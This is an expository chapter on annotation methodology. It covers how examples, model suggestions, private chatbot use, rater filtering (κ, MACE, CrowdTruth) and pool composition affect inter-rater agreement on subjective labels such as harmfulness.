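People who write material for a dataset tend to follow the pattern of the examples in their instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets that test how well language models understand text, all with questions that crowdworkers wrote after reading a few examples. On average, 73 per cent of a dataset's examples shared one short word pattern, and about 61 per cent of the workers' questions repeated it. For questions about the duration of events, all three examples used "how long", and so did 88 per cent of the questions in the dataset. Sometimes the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the examples. In a dataset called Quoref, some version of "what is the name" appeared in 36 per cent of the examples and nearly 60 per cent of the workers' questions.

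Some of this repetition would have happened anyway, because "how long" is the obvious way to ask about duration. To find out how much, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, from instructions with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68 per cent of the questions written with examples and 38 per cent of those written without. For "what is the name", the figures were 32 and 8 per cent. The sample is small, but the difference is large in both tasks.

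The repetition can also inflate test scores, since a model that has learned the common pattern does well on a test where it appears often. Parmar and colleagues compared scores on test questions with and without the pattern.

| Model and training data | Questions with the pattern | Questions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, all training questions | 56.4 | 52.4 |
| Larger models, all training questions | 54.8 | 53.4 |
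| Smaller models, only training questions with the pattern | 55.9 | 42.2 |
| Larger models, only training questions with the pattern | 54.5 | 50.0 |

The inflation is modest when models train on all the data, as they normally would. Part of it may be because questions with the pattern are easier. The larger models were less affected, and all of these models are tiny by today's standards.

The workers in these datasets wrote questions rather than rating anything, so the study is only indirect evidence about raters. The same thing could plausibly happen in a rating task. For example, two raters who have seen a home address marked as harmful may both judge a phone number or an employer's name harmful too. But agreement did not improve when Chiang and Lee added worked examples to a vague instruction. Examples clearly influence what people produce, though there is much weaker evidence that they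 make raters agree.

Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random sample of examples from a large and varied pool. Workers may still imitate their examples, but they won't all imitate the same ones.

### Suggested labels

A suggested label should be a stronger anchor than an example, because it concerns the item the rater is judging. Linguists have long used suggestions to save time. For the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text labelled for grammar, a program guessed each word's part of speech and people corrected the guesses. In the project's 1993 test, people who labelled from scratch agreed on 92.8 per cent of words, and people who corrected the program's output agreed on 96.5 per cent. The researchers concluded that correcting was faster, more consistent and more accurate.

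Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, suspected that some of this agreement was spurious. They gave 360 sentences from essays by learners of English to five students who had spent months labelling grammar. One student labelled each sentence from scratch and a second checked the result. Two others each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence depend on one another. Nobody who checked or corrected labels knew whether a person or a program had produced them. This gave three sets of labels for the same sentences, and the researchers scored both parsers against each set.

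| Labels used as the standard | Score of the Turbo parser | Score of the RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| People started from scratch | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| People corrected Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| People corrected RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers tied when scored against labels that people made from scratch. Each scored about six or seven points higher when people had started from its own output, so a comparison would have favored whichever parser supplied the draft. Each also scored two or three points higher when people had started from the other parser's output. The two parsers had some tendencies in common that people working from scratch did not share.

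Berzak and colleagues also tested whether the corrected labels were better than those made from scratch. For each sentence, the fifth student, who had not worked on it, ranked the competing labels without knowing where they came from. These judges preferred the label made from scratch in 57 to 64 per cent of disagreements, depending on the parser and the kind of label. The comparison slightly favours the labels made from scratch, because two people had worked on them and only one had worked on each of the others. Still, the result suggests that trained people had left many of the parsers' errors uncorrected.

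The damage came mostly from labels that only one parser had suggested. When a student had approved such a label, the judges preferred the human alternative 74 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with a close to even 52 to 58 per cent when both parsers had suggested it. Berzak and colleagues therefore propose that people correct the labels on which several parsers agree and label the rest from scratch. Correct suggestions can remove real errors, and the resulting agreement is worth having. A project can't tell from the agreement figure alone whether this has happened, so it needs to check accuracy before calling the increase artificial or an improvement.

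### Comparing assisted and unassisted raters

Blind judging takes time and needs judges who can recognise a right answer. An easier check is to hide the suggestions from some raters, then measure agreement within each group and between the two groups. For example, suppose there are two possible labels, unassisted raters are right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Two unassisted raters will then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of items.

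Now let each assisted rater copy the suggestion with probability c and otherwise judge alone. Write g for the agreement between two unassisted raters, and m for the agreement between an unassisted rater and the suggestion. Then

agreement between two assisted raters = c² + 2c(1 − c)m + (1 − c)²g,

agreement between an assisted and an unassisted rater = cm + (1 − c)g.

The c² comes from items on which both assisted raters copied the suggestion, so they agree whether or not it is right. The table compares copying half the time with a case in which suggestions only help raters avoid slips.

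| What the suggestions do | Accuracy of assisted raters | Two assisted | One of each | Two unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent half of all slips | 90% | 82% | 74% | 68% |
| Raters copy half the time; suggestions are 80% right | 80% | 76% | 68% | 68% |
| Raters copy half the time; suggestions are 60% right | 70% | 70% | 62% | 68% |

Agreement among assisted raters rises in every row, including the last, where their accuracy falls by ten points. Agreement between assisted and unassisted raters rises only when suggestions bring raters closer to what careful unassisted colleagues would say. It stays level when a suggestion is worth no more than one extra rater, and falls when suggestions lead raters away from those colleagues' judgments. Even a rise between the groups doesn't prove that suggestions improved accuracy, because the program and the unassisted raters may share a mistake.

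In a study by Berzak and colleagues, two students labelled newspaper sentences from scratch and agreed on 88.3 per cent of words. Two more students then each checked one of the two versions, and agreement rose to 90.3 per cent. Copying a shared draft cannot explain the increase, because the checkers started from different drafts. They most likely agreed more because they had removed mistakes.

Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, compared experts who worked with and without a model's suggestions, in medicine and in school teaching. The experts read students' explanations of how they had diagnosed a fictional patient or a pupil's behavioural problems, and marked passages as one of four kinds of reasoning, such as forming a hypothesis or weighing evidence. Three of the five medical experts and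 two of the four teaching experts received suggestions, with instructions to accept only what they would have marked anyway. Agreement among the teaching experts, measured with a version of Krippendorff's alpha for marked passages, changed as follows.

| Phase | Two unassisted | Two assisted | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any suggestions | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| First phase with suggestions | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
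| Second phase | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Third phase | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Schulz and colleagues find this reassuring, because an assisted and an unassisted expert agreed about as well as two unassisted ones. They also found that assisted experts' labels matched the model's more closely than unassisted experts' did, by about 0.1, and consider this bias negligible. They are right that the suggestions did not mislead the experts much. The model agreed with unassisted experts at only about 0.4, so indiscriminate copying would have reduced agreement between assisted and unassisted experts, as in the last row of the arithmetic. The experts accepted just over half of the suggestions and presumably rejected many of the bad ones.

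But the extra agreement between the assisted experts, 0.04 to 0.10, didn't extend to their unassisted colleagues, so it looks artificial by the definition used here, though small. The suggestions may not have caused it, because each within-group figure for teaching comes from a single pair of people. When the suggestions stopped, the assisted pair's lead shrank to 0.02 in one phase but was back at 0.07 in a later one. In medicine, if one phase with a very unusual rater is left out, the assisted experts led by 0.66 to 0.63, hardly more than the 0.67 to 0.65 before they saw any suggestions.

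The suggestions also saved time. Medical experts worked 35 per cent faster than in earlier phases with suggestions and 21 per cent faster without them. In teaching, the figures were 20 and 11 per cent. A project that needs one consistent set of labels from scarce experts may reasonably accept a small amount of artificial agreement in exchange for this speed.

### Language models and subjective labels

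The effect is much larger when crowdworkers review a language model's suggestions on a matter of interpretation. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid vaccines and community support. Five people labelled each excerpt with any of 20 themes that applied, such as mistrust or the influence of family. Some worked unaided, and others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either in a list below the text, in a list identified as AI-generated, or as answers already highlighted.

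When raters worked without help, 40 per cent of the themes that GPT-4 had proposed were chosen by at least three of the five raters, and only 8 per cent by all five. When raters saw the suggestions, 81 to 87 per cent were chosen by a majority and 28 to 38 per cent by everyone. Unanimity was highest when the answers were already highlighted. These figures cover only the themes that GPT-4 suggested, so they don't measure agreement over the whole task. However, Schroeder and colleagues argue that giving several raters the same suggestions inherently raises inter-rater agreement, as we would expect from the arithmetic above.

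The raters weren't simply rushing. They took no less time than the unaided group, though some of that time went to an extra question about the suggestions. They failed about as many comprehension questions and felt more confident. A project manager who checked timing, attention checks and agreement would have seen nothing wrong.

A majority of unaided raters found that speakers based their decisions on data in 4 of the excerpts, while a majority of raters who had seen the list of suggestions found this in 19. A researcher using the labels from the second group would conclude that data was one of the more common reasons for getting vaccinated. GPT-4 also appeared to be a far better labeller when compared with raters who had reviewed its suggestions. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found, was 0.47 against the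 unaided majorities and 0.79 against the majorities who had reviewed its suggestions. The open model Llama 3.1's score rose by a similar amount, from 0.44 to 0.79, when raters reviewed its own suggestions.

It is harder to say how much of the new agreement was mistaken. An unaided rater can easily overlook one of 20 themes and might sincerely accept it once it is pointed out. The unaided majorities are also a shaky standard, because agreement on many themes was low to begin with. But a rater who is unsure whether a theme applies may accept it merely because it is plausible, as people without opinions tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. The experiment has no blind judges to separate these explanations, and some themes may have no right answer. It does show that most of the unanimity about GPT-4's suggestions depended on seeing them, so researchers should not report it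 as a shared reading that raters reached on their own.

GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are long out of date. Newer models would probably make better suggestions, which would also give raters more reason to accept them without much thought. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing the model's confidence, or several alternative answers, might reduce its influence on raters. They also note that experts, or members of the community in question, might resist that influence better than crowdworkers do.

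### Chatbots that raters consult in private

Raters can also get machine suggestions that their employer never meant them to have. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that firms working for OpenAI had dismissed contractors for doing their tasks with AI. One contractor admitted it and shared a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Another said that people are caught all the time. Mercor, which supplies such contractors, told Cox that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. The summer before, New Scientist had described workers who admitted to the same thing, according to *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026). These journalists' accounts of individual workers show that the practice exists but not how common it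 is.

Surveys give some idea of how common it might be. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people in total and found signs of language-model help in under 10 per cent of responses on the recruitment platform Prolific, but over 80 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In another survey of about 800 Prolific users, reported by TechRound, nearly a third said they had used AI for at least some answers. Because that figure counts anyone who has ever done this, both Prolific results can be right. Prolific's own research found little sign of AI agents completing surveys by themselves, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). That is a different problem from people pasting questions into a chatbot. The political scientist Sean Westwood pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders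 test its detection tool.

None of this work measured whether private use of chatbots makes raters agree more, though it is reasonable to infer that it does. Raters who ask the same chatbot and accept its answer share an anchor, just as if their employer had supplied it. Using different chatbots may not reduce this effect much. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with an F1 score of 0.62, higher than either model's score against the unaided raters, and the two parsers that Berzak and colleagues tested also had tendencies in common.

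If the inference is right, the effect should depend heavily on how many raters copy a chatbot's answers. Copying guarantees agreement only when both members of a pair copy, and the chance of that is the square of the share who copy. It is 1 in 100 when 10 per cent of raters copy, and 64 in 100 when 80 per cent do. If the earlier raters, who agree on 68 per cent of items, all copied from the same chatbot when they used one, and its answers were about as good as one rater's, agreement would be 68.3 per cent with 10 per cent copying and 88.5 per cent with 80 per cent copying. Chatbots would therefore barely affect the statistic on a platform where few raters use them, but could account for most of the agreement beyond chance if use were heavy.

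Real raters will be less uniform than that. Some may use a chatbot only to write the comments that go with their ratings, and others may phrase the question differently and get a different answer. Misconduct can also reduce agreement. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they chose replies at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

Employers can't easily compare assisted and unassisted raters here, because they don't know which raters are using AI. The instructions that Cox obtained tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a rater's work rather than rely on AI detectors. Contractors described signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work, but these help little when the output is a single click. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study in which crowdworkers labelled posts about well-being, asked participants not to use AI, blocked known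 AI browsing agents, and flagged anyone who selected and copied the text of a post. The researchers acknowledge that no such protocol can rule out AI use. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, and found that countermeasures reduced the use of language models but did not necessarily improve the data. Records of copying and typing could divide raters into probable users and probable non-users. If the probable users agree closely with one another but not with the rest, the chatbot is a likely reason.

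## How removing raters who disagree raises agreement

Guidelines, examples and suggestions raise agreement by changing the labels raters give. A project can also raise agreement by dropping some raters, without changing any labels. Suppose ten raters judge a batch of contested replies like the one about the landlord. Seven always say "harmful" and three always say "safe". Ten raters form 45 pairs, of which 24 agree, so agreement is 53 per cent. The project then scores each rater by average agreement with the others, removes the rater with the lowest score, recalculates, and repeats.

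| Raters left | Pairs that agree | Agreement | Average score of a "harmful" rater | Average score of a "safe" rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 harmful, 3 safe | 24 of 45 | 53% | 67% | 22% |
| 7 harmful, 2 safe | 22 of 36 | 61% | 75% | 13% |
| 7 harmful, 1 safe | 21 of 28 | 75% | 86% | 0% |
| 7 harmful | 21 of 21 | 100% | 100% | – |

Removing dissenters raises agreement without changing anyone's opinion. Each removal also makes the next one look more justified, because the remaining dissenters have lost someone who agreed with them. The last of the three dissenters agrees with nobody and looks like a rater who isn't reading the replies.

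The majority label is "harmful" at every step, but the share of raters who object to such replies rises from 70 to 100 per cent. Removing raters can also change the labels if only a few raters see each reply. Three raters drawn at random from the original ten would produce a "safe" majority 18 per cent of the time, while three drawn from those who remain would never produce one.

In a real batch, easy replies partly hide this. Suppose all ten raters agree on 80 replies out of 100, and the same three raters dissent on the other 20. Agreement is 91 per cent before any raters are removed. The dissenters still have the three lowest scores, even though each agrees with the other raters 84 per cent of the time.

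Filtering out raters or their labels is common practice. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. They list control questions, filtering and the dismissal of raters among the established ways to manage quality, but note that few studies have measured how such methods affect quality or agreement. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) go too far in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers, when they argue that high agreement scores require researchers to eliminate divergent raters or labels. Detailed guidelines can also produce high agreement, as Röttger and colleagues found, and sometimes people simply agree. Removal does have the practical advantage of needing no new labels.

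### Scoring raters by their agreement with others

Many projects use the procedure above with Cohen's κ in place of percentage agreement. They calculate each rater's κ with every other rater, average the results, and drop the raters with the lowest averages. By this measure, a bad rater is someone whose labels differ from most other raters' labels.

Whether a filter uses κ or percentage agreement matters when a rater gives the same answer every time. Suppose ten honest raters label 100 replies, of which 75 are plainly safe, 5 are plainly harmful and 20 are contested. Seven of the raters call the contested replies safe and three call them harmful. An eleventh rater, a spammer, clicks "safe" every time without reading anything. The spammer agrees with the others 89 per cent of the time on average, and each honest dissenter only 83.5 per cent. A filter based on percentage agreement would therefore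 remove all three dissenters before the spammer. A filter based on κ would remove the spammer first, because a rater who never varies gets a κ of 0 with everyone who does, while the dissenters average 0.39.

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a statistical model that Dirk Hovy and colleagues published in 2013. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, describe how it works:

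1. Each item has one true label, which nobody observes.
2. Each rater has a competence θ, between 0 and 1. On any given item, the rater is spamming with probability 1 − θ.
3. A rater who isn't spamming gives the true label. A rater who is spamming picks a label according to a personal habit, such as "safe" nine times in ten.
4. The software estimates the true labels, the competences and the habits together, from the observed labels alone.

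MACE can't represent honest disagreement because it treats any vote that differs from the true label as spam. If it infers that "harmful" is the true label of the contested replies, it treats the "safe" votes as spam, and the estimated competence of the three dissenters falls. Researchers mostly use MACE to weight votes when they estimate the right answer, which doesn't require removing anyone. But some have also removed raters whose estimated competence fell below a cutoff.

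CrowdTruth, another widely used method, starts from the idea that disagreement often means an item is ambiguous. It gives each rater a quality score:

quality = agreement with other raters × agreement with the combined labels on each item.

The combined labels used to score a rater exclude that rater's own. Disagreement lowers a rater's score less on an item that divides everyone, and agreement with a low-scoring rater raises it less. Because the scores depend on one another, the software recalculates them until they stabilize.

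Multiplying the two kinds of agreement heavily penalises raters in the minority. On the contested replies alone, and without the weights, a majority rater in the original ten scores 0.67 × 0.89 = 0.60, and a dissenter scores 0.22 × 0.27 = 0.06. The weights would widen the gap, since the dissenters' agreement with one another gets little weight once their scores are low. If the batch also contains easy replies, however, the allowance for ambiguous items helps the dissenters.

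Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) write in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* that they want to find workers who disagree constantly, not penalise disagreement with the majority. Their main rule marks workers as spammers if their agreement scores fall outside the standard deviation for the task, and the researchers check a sample by hand. Among the ten raters, average agreement is 53 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 points, so the rule marks all three dissenters at once. If scores follow a bell curve, about one worker in six falls more than a standard deviation below the average, even if nobody is spamming.

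Balayn and Bozzon (2019), in *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference*, tried CrowdTruth on 100,000 Wikipedia comments that about 3,500 workers had rated for toxicity. They found three kinds of worker whose labels differed from the majority's: spammers, people who made occasional mistakes, and people who interpreted the comments differently. When they reduced the five-point scale to toxic or not toxic, CrowdTruth identified the spammers well. It could not distinguish occasional mistakes from valid minority judgements. Once they had removed the spammers, only 10.5 per cent of the remaining workers always agreed with the majority, so occasional disagreement was normal.

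### Gold items, attention checks and approval rates

Gold items let a project test raters against an answer key instead of against one another. The project then counts raters as bad if they disagree with whoever wrote the key. This works well if nobody could reasonably dispute the key. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) describes one project that took its gold standard from tweets with perfect agreement. If a project used the advice about the landlord as a gold item, with "harmful" as the answer, it would fail three in ten honest raters for their opinion.

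Strict rules also remove careful people. *You Are What You Annotate* covers another project in which the researchers discarded all data from anyone who missed even one control item. Suppose a careful rater misses 2 per cent of items. With ten control items, that rule would exclude 18 per cent of careful raters, while a rule that allowed one miss would exclude under 2 per cent.

Attention checks test whether a rater is reading. For *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), trained in-house raters scored answers from language models, and the researchers mixed in answers they had altered to deserve low scores. They removed raters who repeatedly failed to notice the altered answers, and had other raters redo their items. In the resulting data, all three raters agreed 81 per cent of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.28. Such checks should rarely flag raters for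 sincere disagreement, because few people would think an altered answer deserved a high score. They can still flag honest raters, who sometimes fail attention checks for innocuous reasons, as Fleisig and colleagues note from earlier research.

Approval-rate thresholds limit who can rate before anyone sees an item. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, people who post tasks can accept or reject each piece of work, and many admit only workers with a very high acceptance rate. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) reviews the research on such rules and surveys workers about them. It cites a 2021 study in which quality dropped significantly below thresholds of 99 per cent approval and about 2,500 accepted tasks, as well as workers' complaints that a 99 per cent threshold mainly shuts out newcomers. The arithmetic supports the complaint,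 since one rejection in 50 tasks puts a worker at 98 per cent, while someone with 5,000 tasks can have 50 rejections and still be at 99 per cent.

Some projects also require Amazon's "Masters" qualification, which 56 per cent of the respondents called unreasonable. One respondent said Amazon has given it to nobody since 2019, so the requirement would exclude everyone who joined later. Whether a worker meets a threshold also depends on the judgements of earlier employers. If those employers rejected work for departing from the majority, the next project will exclude some dissenters before they label anything for it.

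### Testing the filters on known spammers

Researchers can test whether a filter removes spammers or dissenters only if they have data in which someone has identified the spammers by other means and kept their labels. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and could use only two. Many of the others had no record of who the spammers were, or their creators no longer had the spammers' labels.

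| | DICES-350 | MTurk survey |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this chatbot conversation safe? | What is your experience of crowdwork? |
| Items and scale | 350 conversations, 3 points | 16 questions, 7 points |
| Raters | 123 | 207 |
| Marked as spammers | 19 (15%) | 40 (19%) |

The conversations come from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which was designed to record how views of safety differ between demographic groups. The survey is by Huang and colleagues. In both datasets, every rater answered every question. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by average κ, by MACE competence and by CrowdTruth quality, and removed increasing numbers of the lowest scorers. For comparison, they also removed raters at random. They counted how many raters each method correctly sorted into spammers and non-spammers.

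A method that removes nobody classifies 85 per cent of raters correctly in DICES and 81 per cent in the survey, because those raters are not spammers. A filter is more accurate than this only if most of the raters it removes are spammers, since removing a spammer adds one correct decision and removing an honest rater subtracts one.

In the survey, none of the filters beat the baseline. At every cutoff, at least half of the people removed were honest workers. In DICES, κ and MACE beat the baseline as long as they removed fewer than 10 per cent of raters, and did best when they removed 2 to 4 per cent. That is at most five people, so even the best setting left at least 14 of the 19 spammers in the pool. CrowdTruth quickly fell below the baseline, as random removal did.

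The remaining labels became more uniform. Fleisig and colleagues measured entropy, which is high when the labels on an item spread evenly over the options and zero when everyone gives the same label. Entropy generally fell as the filters removed more people, and fell fastest under CrowdTruth, even though its creators wanted to preserve disagreement. Removing people at random did not have this effect. The standard deviation of the labels fell under all three filters in the survey, but in DICES only CrowdTruth lowered it consistently.

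To check whether the more uniform labels were also closer to what honest raters think, Fleisig and colleagues compared the average label on each item after filtering with the average among all the raters not marked as spammers. Every filter eventually widened the gap between the two. In the survey, the gap hardly changed while the filters removed fewer than 5 per cent of workers, but it grew after that. In DICES, it grew much faster under CrowdTruth than under the other methods. The researchers conclude that projects should remove fewer than 5 per cent of raters on the basis of their labels.

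They trace the problem to a wrong assumption about how spammers behave. Agreement-based filters work best when spammers click at random, but in both datasets, most of the actual spammers had scores and entropy indistinguishable from everyone else's. Those who did stand out gave nearly the same answer every time.

Experiments with artificial spammers support this explanation. All three filters caught spammers who answered at random. CrowdTruth and κ missed spammers who always gave the dataset's most common answer. MACE caught every one of these in DICES but failed in the survey, where one answer was the most common on most questions. There, the spammers' labels matched MACE's estimate of the truth exactly, so the spammers looked more competent than the honest workers.

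The failure of κ is odd, since a rater who always gives the same answer should score 0 with every rater whose answers vary. One possible reason is that the formula gives 0/0 when both raters always give the same answer, so the ranking may depend on how the software handles missing values. On the real spammers in DICES, κ did about as well as MACE.

This evidence comes from only two datasets, and their spam labels are themselves the result of quality checks. In DICES, Aroyo and colleagues flagged raters by hand, for reasons that included suspiciously fast work and giving every conversation the same label. The finding that recognisable spammers answer too uniformly is therefore partly built into DICES, where it is also clearest. The survey has less of this problem because Huang and colleagues looked for spam in the workers' written answers, not in their ratings. Both datasets count undetected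 spammers as honest and wrongly flagged dissenters as spammers. Still, such errors don't easily explain why the filters made the labels more uniform while random removal did not.

### Why projects still need to remove spam

Keeping every rater can also produce the wrong label. Suppose 55 per cent of honest raters would call a reply "harmful", but 15 per cent of the pool always clicks "safe". Then "harmful" gets only 0.85 × 55 = 47 per cent of the votes, and the majority label becomes "safe". That much spam is realistic. Huang and colleagues dropped 59 of their 207 responses for spam or incompleteness, although they had admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 97 per cent.

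Bad labels also remain in widely used datasets. Klie and colleagues cite estimates that 6.1 per cent of the labels are wrong in the test portion of CoNLL-2003, a standard collection for recognising names in text, and 23.9 per cent in TACRED, which records relations between people, organisations and other things. The estimate for GoEmotions, a set of comments labelled by emotion, is 30 per cent, though some of those "errors" may be sincere differences over what a comment expresses. Such errors distort the scores of every model that researchers test on the data.

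Two spammers who both click "safe" on every item agree perfectly, so removing them can lower the agreement figure. When MACE correctly removed the artificial spammers from DICES, the remaining labels became more varied. A rise in agreement after filtering is therefore poor evidence that the people removed were spammers.

### Grounds for removal other than dissent

The time a rater takes is evidence of effort that doesn't depend on the rater's opinion, but it is easy to fake. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 41.5 per cent of workers said that when a task has a minimum time, they spend the extra minutes on something else. Another 22.4 per cent said that someone had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. Huang and colleagues recommend acting only on times too short to be humanly possible. They found it easiest to spot spammers by requiring written answers, although they expected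 better text generators to weaken that method.

A project can also discourage spam without removing any raters. On tasks where "none of these" was the quickest answer, Dumitrache and colleagues required workers who chose it to explain why, so it was no longer a shortcut.

Self-consistency is a more direct way to separate dissenters from careless raters. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes measuring it by repeating some items, and finds theoretical and numerical advantages over checking raters against experts. This check needs no answer key, so raters with an unpopular opinion pass if they answer consistently, but so do spammers who always choose the same answer.

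Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025), in *ARTICLE*, tried to measure consistency without repeating items. They gave a small language model ten of a rater's labels for offensive comments and had it predict that rater's other labels. If the predictions had an F1 score below 0.45, they removed the rater as inconsistent. This removed about 30 per cent of the raters in one dataset and 45 per cent in the other, far more than the few per cent that Fleisig and colleagues recommend.

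Dutta and colleagues then used the remaining labels to predict what Democrats, Republicans and independents would find offensive. For Democrats, the F1 score was 0.70 in the larger dataset and 0.62 in the smaller one, compared with 0.67 and 0.45 when CrowdTruth had chosen the raters. The results for the other groups were similar. Part of this gain results from the method itself, because the researchers removed the raters who were hard to predict and tested the model on labels from the rest.

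The two methods flagged quite different raters. Dutta and colleagues counted the lower-scoring half of raters as inconsistent and compared them with those rated poor by CrowdTruth. Of the raters flagged by either method, both methods flagged 35 to 40 per cent in the larger dataset, depending on the language model, but only 16 to 20 per cent in the smaller one. If CrowdTruth also flagged half the raters, two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 33 per cent. Agreement with the pool therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether raters are consistent with themselves.

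Predictability is also an imperfect measure of consistency. A rater who calls every comment offensive is easy to predict and would probably pass, although Fleisig and colleagues found that recognisable spammers behave this way. A rater with a coherent but unusual view may be hard to predict from ten examples. One rater whom Dutta and colleagues present as inconsistent accepted a comment containing a racial slur, but the comment was casual praise for a basketball player, so the label may reflect a considered view of how people use the word. The same rater marked a warm remark about former students as offensive, which is harder to defend. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet reliably distinguish justified disagreement from inconsistency.

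The method generally kept a larger share of Democrats than of Republicans or independents, so a project that used it would change the political make-up of its pool. Removal for inconsistency can also change the verdicts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that it flipped the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

A project can keep the removed labels and report agreement with and without them, whatever the reason for removal. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers and found that papers often omit agreement values and how researchers settled disagreements. They say every paper should report any filtering done after labelling.

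Aroyo and colleagues left the flagged raters' labels in the public version of DICES, which allowed Fleisig and colleagues to test the filters on it. Such records also let outsiders check where the removed raters disagreed with the rest. In the batch with 80 easy replies and 20 contested ones, the three dissenters give the same answer as everyone else on all the easy replies. Someone choosing between "harmful" and "safe" at random would match the others on only about 40 of those 80.

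## How the choice of raters decides what they agree on

A project's pool of raters narrows before the project removes anyone. Suppose the company wants to know what adults in its own country think of the advice about the landlord. Some of them can't read the language of the task. Others have never heard of the rating platform or won't work for what it pays. Still others fail the qualification test or quit after the first batch. The people who remain may agree simply because they resemble one another.

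### How a pool narrows

Survey researchers sort these losses into two types. Coverage error comes from people who had no chance of taking part, such as those without an account on the platform, and non-response error comes from people who could have taken part but refused or dropped out. Country, language, platform and qualification tests mostly limit coverage, while pay and boredom mostly affect response. Either kind of loss distorts the result only if the missing people would have answered differently from those who took part.

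For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 candidate records for safety datasets that report both their raters' demographics and where the raters come from, and found only eight. In one, 97 per cent of the raters came from a single cultural zone, a group of countries with similar values in the World Values Survey. The reported nationalities may also be misleading, because crowdworkers with more than one may report whichever earns them the most.

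Projects that try to recruit a varied pool of raters often fall short. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, screened workers on Mechanical Turk for racial and political diversity, yet 85 per cent of their 641 participants were White and 59 per cent were liberal. Aroyo and colleagues wanted equal numbers of raters from three age groups for DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, but recruited 56 members of Generation Z, 36 millennials and 31 older people. They then dropped 19 raters for poor work, 14 of them men. Fleisig and colleagues found that automatic filters often remove people who disagree, which can narrow a pool further.

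Hiring more people from the same pool doesn't solve this. Suppose the country is evenly split on whether the landlord reply is harmful, but 70 per cent of the platform's users think it is.

| Raters | Range that would contain 95% of results | Typical distance from the true 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the platform | 42–98% | 25 points |
| 100 from the platform | 61–79% | 21 points |
| 1,000 from the platform | 67–73% | 20 points |
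| 10 drawn at random from the country | 19–81% | 16 points |

Adding platform users makes the estimate more precise, but it converges on the wrong figure. A thousand of them give a less accurate estimate on average than ten people drawn at random from the country. Two platform users also agree more often than two random adults, 58 per cent of the time compared with 50 per cent.

### Beliefs, votes and experts

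The example assumes the platform's users think differently from everyone else. Sap and colleagues measured how strongly people's beliefs are associated with their ratings of toxic language. Each of their 641 participants rated 15 posts, five of which expressed prejudice against Black people, and then answered questions about their beliefs. The table converts the reported associations into rough shares of the variation between participants in how offensive they found those five posts.

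| Characteristic of the participant | Association with offensiveness ratings | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 | 20% |
| Support for free offensive speech | r = −0.39 | 16% |
| Conservative rather than liberal | r = −0.37 | 14% |
| Woman rather than man | d = 0.32 | 2–3% |
| Black rather than White | d = 0.30 | 1% |

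Here r is a correlation and d is the gap between two group averages in standard deviations. Race explains little partly because only 13 per cent of participants were Black, but even in an evenly divided pool the same gap would account for only about 2 per cent. The 26 per cent for racist beliefs is less surprising because the scale and the rating partly measure the same opinion. The scale covers such things as denial of racial inequality, and one of the five posts is a claim that racism against Black people isn't a big deal.

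In a second study, Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six raters per post. For prejudiced posts, only the three beliefs at the top of the table still had significant or nearly significant associations with the ratings. More conservative participants rated prejudiced posts as less toxic but posts in African American English as more toxic. The politics of a rater pool can therefore affect which posts it labels toxic, even if the total number hardly changes.

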